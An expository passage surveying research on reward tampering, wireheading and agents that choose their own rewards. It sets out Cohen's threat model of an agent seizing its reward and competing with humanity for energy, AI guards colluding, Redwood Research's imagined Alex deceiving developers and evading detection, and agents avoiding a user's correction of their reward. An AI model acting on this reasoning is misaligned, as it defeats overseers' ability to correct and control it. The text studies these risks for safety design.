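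A sheet of paper with a 1 on it, held in front of the camera, works only until someone removes it. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the agent to keep raising the probability that the camera will go on seeing a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

Cohen sets out the assumptions behind this in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and that it plans rationally when it is uncertain. It doesn't regard the camera as a far less plausible source than the box, and it can easily test which is the source. Some of its possible actions would give it secure control of its reward. It can also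 beat less capable opponents, including people, at any winnable contest.

The argument needs fewer assumptions when an agent sets its own reward. The agent already knows where its reward comes from, so it doesn't need to form or test hypotheses about this. The argument still applies only if the agent plans rationally, has powerful enough actions, can overcome human opposition, and cares about the distant future. The agent must also count the reward it will actually receive, since an agent that scores every future by a constant rule loses nothing when someone intervenes.

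One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent able to build a defence against comets could more easily alter its own code. Cohen replied that setting a memory cell to its maximum isn't enough, because people might shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would also have to secure the computer. It wouldn't stop at a very high level of safety either. If it could cut its risk of missing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so, because its reward function doesn't penalise using energy.

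A designer could include a penalty for energy use in the reward function, and the agent would then stop adding protection once the penalty outweighed the benefit. But an agent that can choose its own reward function could remove the penalty.

The hosts also objected that training uses reward to select agents without making them want it, just as a breeder can pick the best of ten dogs without the dogs learning why. Cohen answered that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat the score it sees as evidence of what it should be doing, and that an agent that collects far more reward than any person could is probably trying to. This answer is reasonable for agents that must discover their goals as they go, but weaker for systems trained on one narrow task. Cohen himself expects that a chess program would treat winning at chess as the source of its reward and would not consider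 the computer that records the win.

Using other AI systems as guards might not help. Cohen argues that if the guards would also seize control of their rewards given the chance, a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave this way. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) had already described an agent with such a limit. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time it could affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually has no use for power in the outside world. However, the algorithm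 needs far too much computation to run, and inside the room the agent still has an incentive to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Satisfying cheap preferences on purpose

If an AI system would resist its developers mainly to get a reward they could provide at almost no expense, they could promise to provide it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends that developers consider this for preferences they never intended to create, such as wanting a grader to give a high score. It argues that refusing to satisfy such a preference needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

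The post describes an imaginary AI called Alex that wants high reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. When they catch Alex, they penalize it in training, which teaches it to avoid detection. In an alternative scenario, the developers find out what Alex wants and learn that it would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. They then compute a training update with a reward of 1 after each task, unless they have caught Alex undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Alex doesn't care whether they use the updated model, so they don't need to deploy it.

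A constant reward leaves an agent idle, and a guaranteed reward alone likewise gives Alex no reason to prefer good work to bad. The bonus provides that reason. Adding the guarantee to every option doesn't change their order, so a pure reward maximizer should try as hard for the bonus with the guarantee as without it. Redwood Research makes this point too, but warns that a real system might get lazier, for example by giving up after its code has failed a test several times. It suggests measuring the effect before wide deployment and perhaps correcting it with a little training.

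To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, adjusting the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If all its unintended preferences were cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability that the developers would keep their promise. An AI that was 90% sure they would keep it would need a chance of success above about 89%.

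The promise does nothing about more ambitious goals. If 90% of an AI's motivation were easy to satisfy and the other 10% were a desire for power, satisfying the 90% could leave the desire for power as the main driver of its behavior, though the AI would still risk losing its payment if its developers caught it. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In an informal trial of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

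Cohen's agent and Alex differ mainly in how far ahead they look. The procedure assumes that the AI's preferences concern one task at a time, so a reward at the end of the task satisfies them. An agent that wants maximal reward forever would still care what happened after the last reward.

The method also requires the developers to be able to withhold the reward they offer. An agent that can set its own reward to 1 already has what they would offer. They could still promise not to interfere with it, but then they would have to leave a useless agent running.

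## By which standard an agent judges a new reward

The argument for trivial goals assumes that an agent ranks reward functions by how much reward it would collect under each. But an agent that already has a reward function can instead rank the candidates by how well adopting each would serve its current one, which often reverses the ranking.

Suppose the corridor robot has the reward its designer intended, which gives 1 for every step the robot begins in cell 10, where the parcel lies. At γ = 0.9, walking there and staying is worth 3.49. Someone now offers the robot the constant reward, which gives 1 per step everywhere. If the robot judges the swap by the new reward, the swap is worth 10, so it accepts. If it judges by its present reward, the swap's value depends only on how much time the robot would then spend in cell 10, and how soon. If it would never move again, the swap is worth 0,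 and it refuses. It would also refuse if it expected to wander at random, because it would reach cell 10 late and stay only briefly, making the swap worth less than 0.1.

Offering a larger reward makes no difference. A robot that counts only steps in cell 10 still values a constant reward of 1,000 per step at 0.

### How an agent values a change to itself

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that chooses two things at every step: an action in the world and the reward function it will use from then on. Let $u_k$ be the reward function in force at step $k$, and $h_k$ the history up to and including that step. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the function it will have adopted by then. A *realistic* agent scores every future step by the function it has now, at time $t$:

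$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right], \qquad Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

The realistic agent also foresees that a new reward function will change its behaviour. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present function too, but predicts its future actions as if the new function would not affect them. An ignorant corridor robot expects to walk to cell 10 whether or not it accepts the constant reward, so it has no preference between accepting and refusing.

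| Agent | Reward function it judges by | What the robot expects to do after the swap | Value of keeping the parcel reward | Value of swapping | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Anything | 3.49 | 10 | It may come to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | Walk to cell 10 | 3.49 | 3.49 | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Stay where it is | 3.49 | 0 | It resists correction |

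Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change into versions of itself that also act optimally by its original reward function. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would choose a worse action after any observation has a lower expected value than the current agent, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies to each successor it accepts.

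Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. If the chess agent that could type a command to make its reward always 1 were realistic, it wouldn't type the command, because its modified self would get the same reward for any move and so would win fewer games.

The idea predates this proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems would protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. Bill Hibbard reached the same conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement, a condition that Everitt and colleagues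 removed.

A realistic agent can still adopt a new reward if doing so serves its present one. Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted bird ate more worms when it received a bonus for neglected actions, so a realistic bird that could predict this would accept the bonus. However, the bird needed the bonus because it couldn't plan far enough ahead, and the same weakness would make it hard to predict that the bonus would help.

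### Letting people correct the reward

An agent that protects its present reward also protects any mistake in it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for a way to avoid this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They call judging a new reward by the present one *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function).

In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks over a certain square, a user there corrects the reward function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

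A standard reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward and foresees the effect of a correction leaves the switches alone. But it walks around the user to avoid being corrected, because a corrected version of itself would take the rocks out again.

An agent of a third design judges by its present reward and plans as if that reward would govern all its later actions. It gains nothing by flipping a switch or avoiding the user, so it does neither. The ignorant agent reasons the same way, and the 2016 paper treats its indifference as a defect because the agent might damage itself, but here the indifference lets people correct the reward. Everitt and colleagues would choose between the two designs according to whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. The indifferent agent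 also doesn't prepare for a correction. It might push all the diamonds into a corner to make room for rocks, and then be unable to get them out when the user asks for diamonds.

These results depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
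- The reward for a state depends only on the state, and not on which reward function is in force when the agent gets there. A function that gave points for keeping that same function would break this assumption.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction. The indifferent agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see its future reward functions.
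- The agent always has some working reward function.

The agent must also be able to apply its reward function to futures it imagines. An autotelic agent can do this, but an agent that only receives rewards must first learn a model of the reward function.

### What training and small errors do

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, as Cohen and colleagues do, that tampering is the rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. The argument holds for an agent that judges by the reward it will actually receive, but training may not produce such an agent.

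A simple Q-learner could come to behave as if it judged a new reward by that new reward, without comparing reward functions. Suppose one of the corridor robot's actions is to adopt the constant reward, and the designers return the robot to cell 0 with its original reward after each run. The first time it takes that action by chance, it gets a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the run. The update formula treats these rewards like any others, so over repeated runs the estimated value of the swap rises above the 3.49 for walking to the parcel.

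Steven Byrnes describes another kind of agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. It plans with a learned model of the world and chooses among plans using learned estimates of how good they are, which he calls its desires. It can't use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined plan. The reward only affects the agent afterwards, by adjusting its desires when the reward differs from what the agent predicted.

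Such an agent might never come to want reward itself. For example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and as an adult learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to make the person desire the signals. If a desire for reward does develop, Byrnes expects it to be one among others. He therefore objects to Armstrong and colleagues' picture of agents that plan to maximize future reward. Whether his agent would accept the constant reward depends on what it has come to desire, which a designer can't infer from the reward function.

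Even an agent that judges by its present reward can drift away from it by making small errors. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the most such an agent can lose, up to a constant factor, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

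The loss grows because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a change that will destroy all reward from 50 steps ahead lowers the present value by only about 0.05, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 may accept it. When those 50 steps have passed, the loss is 10, the largest possible. With ε at 0.01, the bound on the loss passes 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67.

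Errors of knowledge don't build up in this way. An agent that always chooses the option it judges best, but is slightly wrong about the world or about what people want, loses no more if it can modify itself than if it can't. Tětek and colleagues' figures are for the worst case, in which the agent can make any change to itself at any time and nobody corrects it.

An agent might also keep its reward function but lose its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), drawing on work by Wang and colleagues, warns that changes an agent makes to improve its performance can weaken the conditions for later learning until feedback has little effect.

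### When the agent controls what it sees

Suppose the corridor robot recognises cell 10 through a camera, and its reward function gives 1 whenever the camera shows that cell. If the robot puts a photograph of cell 10 in front of the lens, it gets 1 per step without moving. The photograph is worth 10 by the robot's reward function, which hasn't changed. A robot that judges by its present reward will therefore refuse the constant reward but use the photograph.

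Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use the term *delusion box* for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. The box runs each observation from the environment through a program the agent supplies. They ask which of four idealised agents would use such a box.

An agent that maximizes reward programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Its expected reward per step is at least $p$ if it uses the box and at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$ if it doesn't. The agent will use the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

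An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result programs the box to show that result. In Ring and Orseau's model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the box could show the result in one step and real work would take ten, the agent prefers the box as long as it thinks the box has a slightly better than 1/512 chance of working. An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids relying on the box, because the box would hide the environment from it.

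Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's safeguard would not keep the agent from using the box. The safeguard protects the utility function, but not the observations the function takes as input.

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that has put a photograph in front of its camera can still know that it is in cell 0, and its reward is then 0. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious failures anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misreads.

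Using the photograph is wireheading, like holding paper in front of Cohen and Hutter's camera. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from exploiting a reward function that works as designed but captures the goal badly. Reward tampering includes changing the reward function, the feedback used to train it, or its input.

Whether adopting the constant reward counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function as breaking the conditions under which the user expects it to match the intended one. The corridor robot breaks such a condition if it exploits a bug to install the constant reward. If its designer built it to choose its own reward, the same swap breaks no such condition and is only a trivial choice. A designer can prevent wireheading by making sure the agent never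 controls its reward signal, but that would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to set its own reward.

### Agents still learning what to value

An agent that is still finding out what it should value has no settled present reward. The child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask was in this position. Armstrong and colleagues define the two properties that such a learning process should have in terms of probabilities. Let $h$ be a complete history, π a policy, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it leads to,

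$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\sum_{R}P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same whatever policy the agent follows, from any point onward. It is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment μ fixes its own probabilities for the reward functions, so that

$$P(R \mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

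Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. Until the agent asks a parent, each function has a probability of one half.

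Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks the father and then fetches the stethoscope, it takes three turns and scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it takes the money without asking, it scores half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9, so it takes the money. Under the doctor's reward function, which the agent knows either parent would have confirmed, this earns −0.1.

This is a milder form of the trivial choice. Like a hedonistic agent, the learner scores each course of action by the reward function it will end up with, so it favours actions that lead to one that is easy to satisfy. It can't end up with the constant reward, because its learning process can produce only the banker's function, the doctor's or an even mixture. If one of the parents might tell it to stand still for 10 points a turn, it would ask that parent.

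A penalty may not stop the agent from steering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, and only she will say "banker". The agent still asks her, because it would get 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father.

Judging by the present reward doesn't solve the problem. Before the agent asks anyone, its present reward is the even mixture, which values the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5, so it would take the money whatever its parents might say. Everitt and colleagues (2016) likewise point out that if learning changes a realistic agent's reward function, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

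The learner therefore needs an uninfluenceable process, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still change what's in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

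The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid, the researchers defined the correct reward as the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. With that definition, an agent that knew she would say "doctor" went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

The method has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". And an agent that can't alter a person's preferences may still try to discover them in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user.

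There may also be no single fact to discover, because people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for an AI system that serves someone whose preferences it can influence. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is positive from the third exposure onward.

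A system that scores every step by Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. But if he was a believer at the start, the same system will try to keep him one, and to win him back if he changes his mind. Judging by an initial reward therefore entrenches whatever preferences the person started with.

A more cautious standard accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. For the corridor robot, if keeping the parcel reward counts as doing nothing, this standard would rule out switching to the constant reward. Both options score 10 under the constant reward, but under the parcel reward switching scores 0 and keeping scores 3.49. The standard would also rule out most changes on which an old and a new reward disagree. Carroll and colleagues found that in some of their examples it allowed only inaction. They conclude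 that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Which agents already have a fixed standard

An agent that is free to choose its reward tends to choose a trivial one if it scores a change by what it will receive afterwards. Planners that are hedonistic by design have this problem, as do simple learners that can try a swap repeatedly. Agents that can steer what they learn to value have a milder form of it. A realistic agent judges a change by its present reward, so it doesn't need another standard to keep it from choosing a trivial reward. This protection depends on how good the agent's original reward is and how well the agent can predict what a change will do.

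Most systems that sample or write their own goals use neither standard. They select the next goal by a separate rule, such as learning progress or novelty, without regard to the current goal. An agent that judged new goals by its current one would rarely move on. For example, a robot whose goal is to stay in cell 10 would give the goal of staying in cell 7 a value of 0, however much it might learn there. To keep acquiring new goals, an agent therefore needs a standard that stays the same while its goals change. An agent choosing its first reward also needs such a standard, because it has no current reward to judge by.

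## The proposal of a fixed meta-reward

A fixed meta-reward would be such a standard. The agent may choose or learn the reward function it pursues, but a separate function, which the agent cannot change, scores the choice. The corridor robot could reward itself for reaching cell 7, for entering new cells or for standing still. The score for each of these rewards would be the number of steps the robot then spent in the parcel's cell.

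The proposal changes only the ranking that led to trivial goals. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of reward functions on offer, and $h$ the history of agent $A$ over its whole life. The old ranking and the new one are

$$R_{\text{trivial}}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\ \Big|\ A \text{ learns from } R\Big]$$

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\ \big|\ A \text{ learns from } R\big]$$

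In the upper formula, R determines both the agent's behaviour and its score, so an R that gives high rewards scores best. In the lower formula, R determines only the behaviour, and F determines the score.

The lower formula is the optimal reward problem. In Singh and colleagues' version, the expectation is also over all the environments the agent might face, and $A$ stands for everything else about the agent, including its learning rule and memory. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. $F$ can be any function of the agent's whole life. In their experiments, the discount factor is part of the agent, and $F$ is simply the number of meals eaten.

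Singh and colleagues call R the primary reward and use "primal" for needs and drives such as hunger. These terms can mislead because the standard that stays fixed is F.

Gershman notes that any two-level problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary single-level one by adding the agent's goal and internal condition to the description of the state. Keeping two levels lets the agent learn a policy in a much smaller space of states once it has settled on a goal. But it may persist with a goal that has turned out badly, as people often do.

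### A robot that plans three steps ahead

If F counts steps in the parcel's cell, the obvious reward is F itself, which gives the robot 1 for every step it begins in cell 10. A robot that could plan the whole journey would need no other reward. But suppose it can compare only the rewards within its next three steps. From cell 0 it can look only as far as cell 3, so every plan it compares earns a reward of 0.

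In this example, the robot stays where it is when its plans tie, the corridor extends to cell 20, and the robot's life lasts 100 steps. The table compares four reward functions using undiscounted totals.

| Reward function | What the robot does | Reward it collects | F (steps in cell 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step everywhere | Stays in cell 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 per step in cell 10 | Stays in cell 0 | 0 | 0 |
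| 1 per step in cell 10, and 0.5 for each new cell | Walks to cell 10 and stays | 95 | 90 |
| 1 per step in cell 10, and 2 for each new cell | Walks past the parcel to cell 20 | 41 | 1 |

The constant reward ranks first by reward collected but ties for last by F. With a bonus of 0.5 for each new cell, the robot moves along the corridor and stops at cell 10, because another step beside the parcel is worth more than another new cell. With a bonus of 2, it continues past the parcel to cell 20, where it can't see the parcel because it can see back only to cell 17.

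The robot rewarded only for the parcel would do better if it tossed a coin between left and right whenever its plans tied. It would then take an average of 49 steps to reach cell 7, from which it could see the parcel, and 52 to reach the parcel itself. The robot with the bonus of 0.5 reaches the parcel in 10 steps.

Like the short-sighted bird, the robot can't foresee that the bonus would help, so it can't solve the optimal reward problem by thinking ahead. A designer with a simulator, or a slower learning process that runs across many lives, has to try out rewards and see how the resulting lives score.

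### Three meanings of "cannot modify"

A standard may be unchangeable because no action the agent could take would alter it. Armstrong and colleagues call this condition uninfluenceable, though they apply it to a reward the agent is learning, and here it applies to F. The post *reward function learning the value function* contrasts a learning process that the agent can influence with looking up what is right on a read-only list. Natural selection has this property for animals, since nothing an animal does changes what counts as leaving descendants. A choice a designer made yesterday also has it, but the machine that computes the score works from a record of that choice, and an agent might be able to change the record.

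Alternatively, the agent could be able to change the standard but have no incentive to. The corridor robot might hold F in its own memory and be free to edit it, but leave it alone because it judges every edit by the current F. This applies the idea behind Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent one level up, so the agent's everyday rewards can change freely while the standard it uses to judge them stays fixed. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, argues that a clear principle of this kind saves designers from having to guess which agents are safe.

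A designer could instead put a penalty for self-modification into F. The 2016 paper on self-modification warns that it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts harmless changes but no others. Its proof that a realistic agent needs no such penalty covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes to F made by the agent's creator or anyone else.

The remaining possibility is physical protection, where the agent would change F if it could, but F is behind a lock. How well the lock protects F depends on how much reward the agent could get without breaking it. Suppose the robot receives F's points as it earns them, judges changes by the points it will actually receive, and needs n steps to break the lock and set its score to 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, breaking the lock is worth 0.9ⁿ × 10, and walking to the parcel is worth 3.49. The robot will therefore break any lock that takes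 fewer than ten steps. A lock that takes eleven steps holds because the parcel is only ten steps away, but it would fail if the parcel were thirty steps away.

Protecting a standard also doesn't make it a good reward. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of designing a bird's brain that already has a hard-coded algorithm for judging song. Rewarding the bird for singing well could make it practise, but the same reward would also affect how it divides its time between practising and foraging.

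Fixing the rule F protects only the rule, not its input. A robot that cannot change F can still hold a photograph of cell 10 in front of the camera that supplies F with images. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems that need separate design principles.

### What searches for a reward have found

In the version of Singh and colleagues' two-box experiment described earlier, food arrived late in each life. In another version, every closed box held food from the start. The world was a six-by-six grid of four connected rooms, with the boxes in two of the corners. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. A life lasted 10,000 steps, and F went up by 1 with each meal.

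The best reward function they found gave 0.7 for a meal when both boxes were open, but 0.3 when the other box was shut. It also gave a hungry agent 0.2 for opening a box while the other was open and 0.1 while the other was shut, with small penalties the rest of the time. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes. This worked well because an open box took ten steps on average to close and the trip between boxes was usually shorter. With the best reward based only on eating, agents mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

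With some of the other candidates, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat enough. The search rejected these because it scored candidates by the number of meals their agents ate. A designer who only wanted to encourage play could easily have picked one of them.

The reward also had to suit the way the agent learned. Even the best reward based only on eating included a penalty of 0.005 for each hungry step. The agents' estimates started near zero, so any action that led to a penalty soon looked worse than the actions they hadn't tried, which led them to explore. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, but it can change how much an agent learns in 10,000 steps. This can affect F, which measures the agent's whole life, including the time spent learning.

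For the same reason, a temporary reward would not have been enough. Engineers often speed up learning with *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that are designed to leave the best policy unchanged and whose influence disappears as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that in the lives where food arrived late, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if it had lasted until the boxes contained food. A shaping reward is also of limited use to an agent that can never carry out the best policy, because it leaves that policy unchanged.

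In their other experiment, the bird that couldn't see the worm ate far more when most of its reward came from taking actions it had neglected. Sorg and colleagues compared it with a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird with the better reward. The reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

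They also gave birds a faulty model of the world. In one environment, a dark room lay between the two corners where worms appeared, and a bird inside couldn't tell which of the room's two squares it was on. Rewarded only for worms, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that the bird would sometimes come out on the other side. In another environment, a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model treated the wind as unrelated to the worm's location, so the bird kept trying to push through the wind.

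The search could combine three rewards: one for eating, one that depended on how badly the model had recently predicted each place, and one for actions the bird had rarely tried. In both environments, the best combination put a large penalty on badly predicted places, and the bird took the longer route.

| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
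| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25 for eating, −1 for bad predictions, 0.05 for untried actions) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible by going round (dark room) or by any route (fan) | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rewards worked almost as well when Sorg and colleagues swapped them between the two environments. This suggests that the searches had found a general rule that an agent with a faulty model should avoid places it can't predict. But the environments are similar, and Sorg and colleagues call the evidence small and preliminary.

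Their last test used a standard problem that they hadn't designed. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at its elbow, and has to swing its tip above a line. F was the number of steps needed to do this 50 times, with fewer being better. The best reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 per step. It helped however finely the agent represented the arm's position, except at the coarsest level. In many cases, improving the reward helped more than improving the representation.

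### Learning the reward by gradient

An exhaustive search treats each reward function as a separate candidate. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, by Zheng, Oh and Singh, builds on Singh and colleagues' framework with a method that instead adjusts the reward function gradually while an agent learns a single task. Zheng and colleagues later extended this to whole lifetimes.

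Let θ be the numbers that determine the policy and η the numbers that determine the reward function. Write $J_R$ for the reward the agent expects to collect and $J_F$ for its expected score under F. One round of learning then has two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}J_R(\theta,\eta), \qquad \eta' = \eta+\beta\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\,\nabla_{\theta'}J_F(\theta')$$

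One step changes the policy to increase reward, and the other changes the reward function to increase F. The term ∂θ′/∂η links the two steps because it measures how much a change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork with the parcel on the right. It turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the chance is initially one half. Its reward is η for turning right and nothing for turning left. With α = 1, raising η from 0 to 1 would raise θ by 0.25 and the chance of turning right by about 0.06. If F gives 1 for reaching the parcel, the expected value of F would also rise by about 0.06, so the method increases η. If the robot also had a reward for turning left, the method would reduce that reward.

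Suppose the upper level used the collected reward as its score instead of F. It could then raise its score by increasing the reward for either turning, whichever way the robot went. Both rewards would grow without limit, and the robot would again have no reason to prefer one turning over the other.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. The agent started each lifetime with a random policy, and only the reward function carried over from earlier lifetimes. A neural network with a memory of the whole lifetime computed the reward. In one world, the agent could collect any of three objects, whose values were fixed within a lifetime but varied between lifetimes. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to A and C in the early episodes and then to whichever was worth more. It discouraged visits to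 B throughout.

In another version, the agent had to fetch a key to unlock the boxes that held the objects. Agents trained on the task's own reward didn't learn to open any box, whereas agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as a strategy the researchers had designed by hand. In a third version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was then working best. This made the agent less committed to that behaviour, so it adapted quickly.

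A rival method that transferred a whole policy instead of a reward did better when the agent stayed the same, because its agents could already navigate. The learned reward was more robust to changes in the agent. When the researchers swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions, the inherited policy did badly. The reward still helped because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there, so a new agent could learn its own way of getting there. The reward even helped agents that used a different learning algorithm.

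Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024, revised 2026), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, come closer to an agent that chooses its own reward. They treat the reward function as a reinforcement learner whose actions are the rewards it gives to another learner at each step. It learns which rewards lead to a higher score by trying them out, so it needs no formula for how its rewards change the other learner's policy. This takes less computation per update than the gradient method, although the signal it learns from may be noisier.

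The learner that gives out rewards can raise its average output to at most about 1.57 per step. If its own score were the total reward it gave out, it could maximize that score by always giving the largest reward, regardless of what the other learner did. Its score was instead the other learner's success at the task, so giving a constant reward would not have helped it.

In each task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. For each task, Pappalardo and colleagues trained the reward function on 50 arrangements of the objects and tested it on 50 others. In each test, a new, randomly initialized policy trained for 4,000 steps. During the tests, the reward function received only an occasional signal, which was −0.2 at the end of a failed episode or between 0.3 and 1 for a success, depending on how quickly the arm succeeded.

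Policies trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained with a detailed hand-written reward for the task. Policies trained directly on the occasional signal made little or no progress. The learned reward did as well on the new arrangements as on the old ones, but much worse when the researchers trained it on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others. The comparison does not account for the earlier training, which used the hand-written reward as its standard. The method can therefore spare later agents the need for detailed feedback, but people still had to provide that feedback for the earlier training.

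### Subtasks that keep the main reward

An agent can also set itself goals without replacing its main reward. Richard Sutton and co-authors propose "reward-respecting subtasks", in which the agent picks a state to aim for and gets a bonus if it stops there. Any main reward it gains or loses along the way still counts.

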